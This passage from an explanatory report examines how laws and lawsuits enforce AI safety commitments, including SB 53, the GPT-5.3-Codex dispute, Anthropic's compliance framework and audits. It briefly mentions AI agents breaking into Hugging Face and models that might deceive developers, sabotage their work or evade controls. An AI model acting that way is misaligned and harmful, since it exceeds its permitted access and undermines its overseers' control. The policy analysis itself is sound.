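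The defence would be much weaker for a safeguard, because an alert that starts next year does nothing for a child who needed help this year. But a loss would be harder to calculate in a class action over a safeguard. The Siri plaintiffs could calculate one because buyers had paid for a phone. Most people use ChatGPT without paying, and an illustrator whose drawings are in its training data may not use it at all. Even for a subscriber, 5.5% of the $20 monthly fee would be $1.10.

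### What investors can claim

Apple's shareholders sued as well. In a class action led by South Korea's National Pension Service, they argue that the delays cost investors billions, Fortune (2026) reports. According to BFA Law, the suit relies on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which prohibits fraud in the buying and selling of securities, and section 20(a), which extends liability to the people who control the company.

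Investors have to prove more than customers do. They must show that a statement was false or misleading, that it was important, that the speaker knew it was false or misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money because of it. On 25 February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss investors' lawsuit over its Siri features. *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (Reuters, 2026) reports Apple's argument that nothing showed it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected. Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents investors, says both sides have finished their written arguments.

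A 1995 federal law gives listed companies further protection for forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts. A statement is protected if the company identifies it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. If a listed company had made the Media Manager announcement, its hedged date and warning about research would have come close to meeting the first condition. The law thus encourages companies to hedge in ways that make their promises less useful to the public. The protection doesn't cover statements about the present, such as a claim that a company is already building something.

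This protection does not cover initial public offerings (IPOs) or private companies that do not yet file public reports. Anthropic has been preparing for an IPO. People who buy shares in an IPO can sue the company over an important false statement in its registration document without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. Courts may still excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, but a safety pledge in a registration document carries more legal risk than the same pledge in a blog post.

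Investor law is still a poor way to enforce safeguards, because it compensates shareholders for a fall in the share price. If a company saves money by dropping a safety promise, its shares may rise, leaving investors with no loss to sue over. The SEC can act even when investors have lost nothing, and in 2024 it obtained $400,000 in penalties from two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had misrepresented their use of AI. Those penalties also concerned claims about what the firms were already doing.

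### California's SB 53

SB 53 avoids most of these difficulties by requiring a large developer to write down its safety rules and then obey them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin (2025), a law firm. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

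- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and comply with it
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
- publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of its risk assessments, no later than when they deploy it
- make no materially false or misleading statement about these risks or their compliance, although statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt

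SB 53 defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law therefore doesn't help people waiting for Media Manager, parental controls or a public watermark detector.

SB 53 is relevant to late model cards because it treats a model as deployed once the company makes it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Calling a widely available model a beta may not be enough to qualify for that exception. xAI released Grok 4.20 as a beta seven weeks before publishing its model card, and Grok 4.5 six days before publishing its card, both after the law took effect. If these models were above the computing threshold and xAI had not published the required information elsewhere, the releases look like violations. In its June 2026 framework, xAI also dropped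 its limit on dishonest answers and said only that its approach may change with experience. A court might not accept that as a justification under the law.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the exemption for statements made in good faith. An earlier version would have required audits, but only from 2030, which the committee says would have given the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual audits and allowed first-violation fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, or up to $50 million for a model that took $500 million of computing to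 train.

Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, so a $1 million fine would equal about 26 minutes of revenue. Such a fine is unlikely to change a decision about releasing a model, though a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could cost it far more in lost customers and further lawsuits.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

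Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company rated "High" for cybersecurity, without the safeguards its framework required, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

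The disagreement is about one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, with columns for dangerous capabilities, the harm that could result, and the safeguards. In the safeguards column for High cyber capability, OpenAI says it will require protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. The harm column, however, describes a model that evades OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

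OpenAI defended itself in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, saying it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the autonomy condition to cover the safeguards too. It believed the model lacked such autonomy.

This reading has some merit. The framework calls the safeguards "guidelines" and tells staff to choose them by first identifying how the harm could plausibly happen. If a model cannot work alone for long, the harm may not be possible by this route.

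But the critics' argument is stronger. A second table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model combines long-range autonomy with a High capability of any kind. If the requirement for cyber models also depended on autonomy, it would add almost nothing to that rule. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

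OpenAI's factual claim was also uncertain, because it may well have been right about the model but its evidence was too thin to settle the matter. It had relied on substitutes for a robust test of long-range autonomy, though its internal safety advisers agreed with the conclusion. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage attacks.

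OpenAI could have avoided the dispute within its own rules. Its framework allows a safeguards report to argue that a model lacks autonomous capability, so OpenAI could have written a report making that argument. It could also have amended the framework before the release and published its reasons, which SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, called the episode embarrassing because the law requires so little. He summarized the law as requiring a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

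The good-faith exemption might not protect OpenAI in court. It covers statements, so an honest misreading could excuse what OpenAI said about its compliance. The law has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework, and a judge would have to decide what the table means. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

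A more serious question about the same framework arose in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a model has "Critical" cyber capability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and the founder of Midas told Fortune (2026) that the internal model appeared to have reached that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it was preparing a new version of the framework and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training.

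Officials reacted much faster to the break-in than to the argument about a table. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced on 3 August that 15 states were seeking answers from the company. Bonta had opened an investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting.

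### Anthropic's two documents

OpenAI's framework became binding in California with its detailed commitments included. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains most of its detailed commitments, stayed voluntary. Gallagher calls the compliance document significantly thinner because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She sees this as a sign that even a company with a strong reputation for safety will respond to such a law by minimising its commitments.

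When Anthropic published the document in December 2025, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would continue as its voluntary policy and reflect what it considered best practice, including where that went beyond the law. This is a fair reason to have two documents, since a company may want to try out a strict rule before it accepts fines for breaking it, but it doesn't explain why the binding one had to be so much weaker.

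The law is part of the reason companies make vague commitments. The attorney general can sue over each specific commitment in a compliance framework, but a vague one is almost impossible to violate. OpenAI got into trouble because its table was specific, which gives any company's lawyers a reason to advise vaguer wording.

The difference between the voluntary policy and the compliance framework probably mattered less than it seems for Anthropic's pledge to pause, which the company withdrew in February 2026. If the pledge had been in the framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but Anthropic published both the same day anyway. The law also partly covers the voluntary policy, because its ban on false statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. California could sue if Anthropic claimed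 in that policy to have safeguards that did not exist.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it can't be enforced until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

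The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and separate from the code on marking AI-made content. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework, carry it out and report to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties bind companies whether or not they sign.

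The Commission has had the power to fine developers of these models only since 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to judge how it will use that power, but its possible fines are much larger than California's. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3% would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, whereas under SB 53 California relies mainly on what developers publish or report and what whistleblowers reveal.

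### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI has also accepted duties that apply to no other developer. It began as a non-profit, and to convert into a more conventional company in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the change. Bonta, California's attorney general, signed a binding agreement with OpenAI that October. According to Shopifreaks, the terms require OpenAI to keep an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that the committee could stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed it.

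These undertakings are stronger than SB 53 in that they give someone the power to intervene before a release. The two attorneys general could obtain them because OpenAI wanted something from their offices, much as Italy could demand age checks while ChatGPT was unavailable there. But the committee is part of OpenAI, and if it approves a model too easily, only the attorneys general are in a position to object, because customers and the public are not parties to the agreement.

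### Flexible rules or outside audits

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, has argued that leaving companies to decide what their frameworks require may be a strength of SB 53. As Gallagher presents Ball's view, AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards, so people who understand the technology should take the lead.

The history of the frameworks supports him on this point. Anthropic found within a few years that its own thresholds were too ambiguous to apply, and xAI's dishonesty limit used a test that critics thought measured the wrong thing. If a legislature had copied either into law in 2023 or 2025, companies would now be working to satisfy bad rules.

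Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write technical standards, but objects to leaving the job to the companies that have to meet them. She points to accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the rules, a federal agency supervises it, and outside auditors check the books. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI. Governments would choose the outcomes, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving and checking them.

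Audits can catch a company breaking its own framework, but minimum standards are needed when the framework itself requires too little. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have examined the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex before the release and told the company to comply or amend its framework. An auditor of Anthropic's compliance framework would probably have found nothing wrong, as Gallagher notes, because the document requires so little. Auditing alone could even make matters worse by making a weak framework look officially approved.

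Auditors have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them, as accounting scandals have repeatedly shown. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of those already work closely with developers. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning the auditors and charging developers a fee.

Ball makes a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but it has much less force against checking whether a company did what it wrote, because that doesn't require legislators to predict the technology. A few minimum standards wouldn't require it either. A law could require every framework to say which result triggers which safeguard, and who decides. It could also require companies to announce a weaker rule 30 days before it takes effect, whereas SB 53 lets them publish the change up to 30 days afterwards. Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge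 to pause under such a law, but its employees, customers and critics would have had a month to object.

On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, frontier developers' safety frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States.
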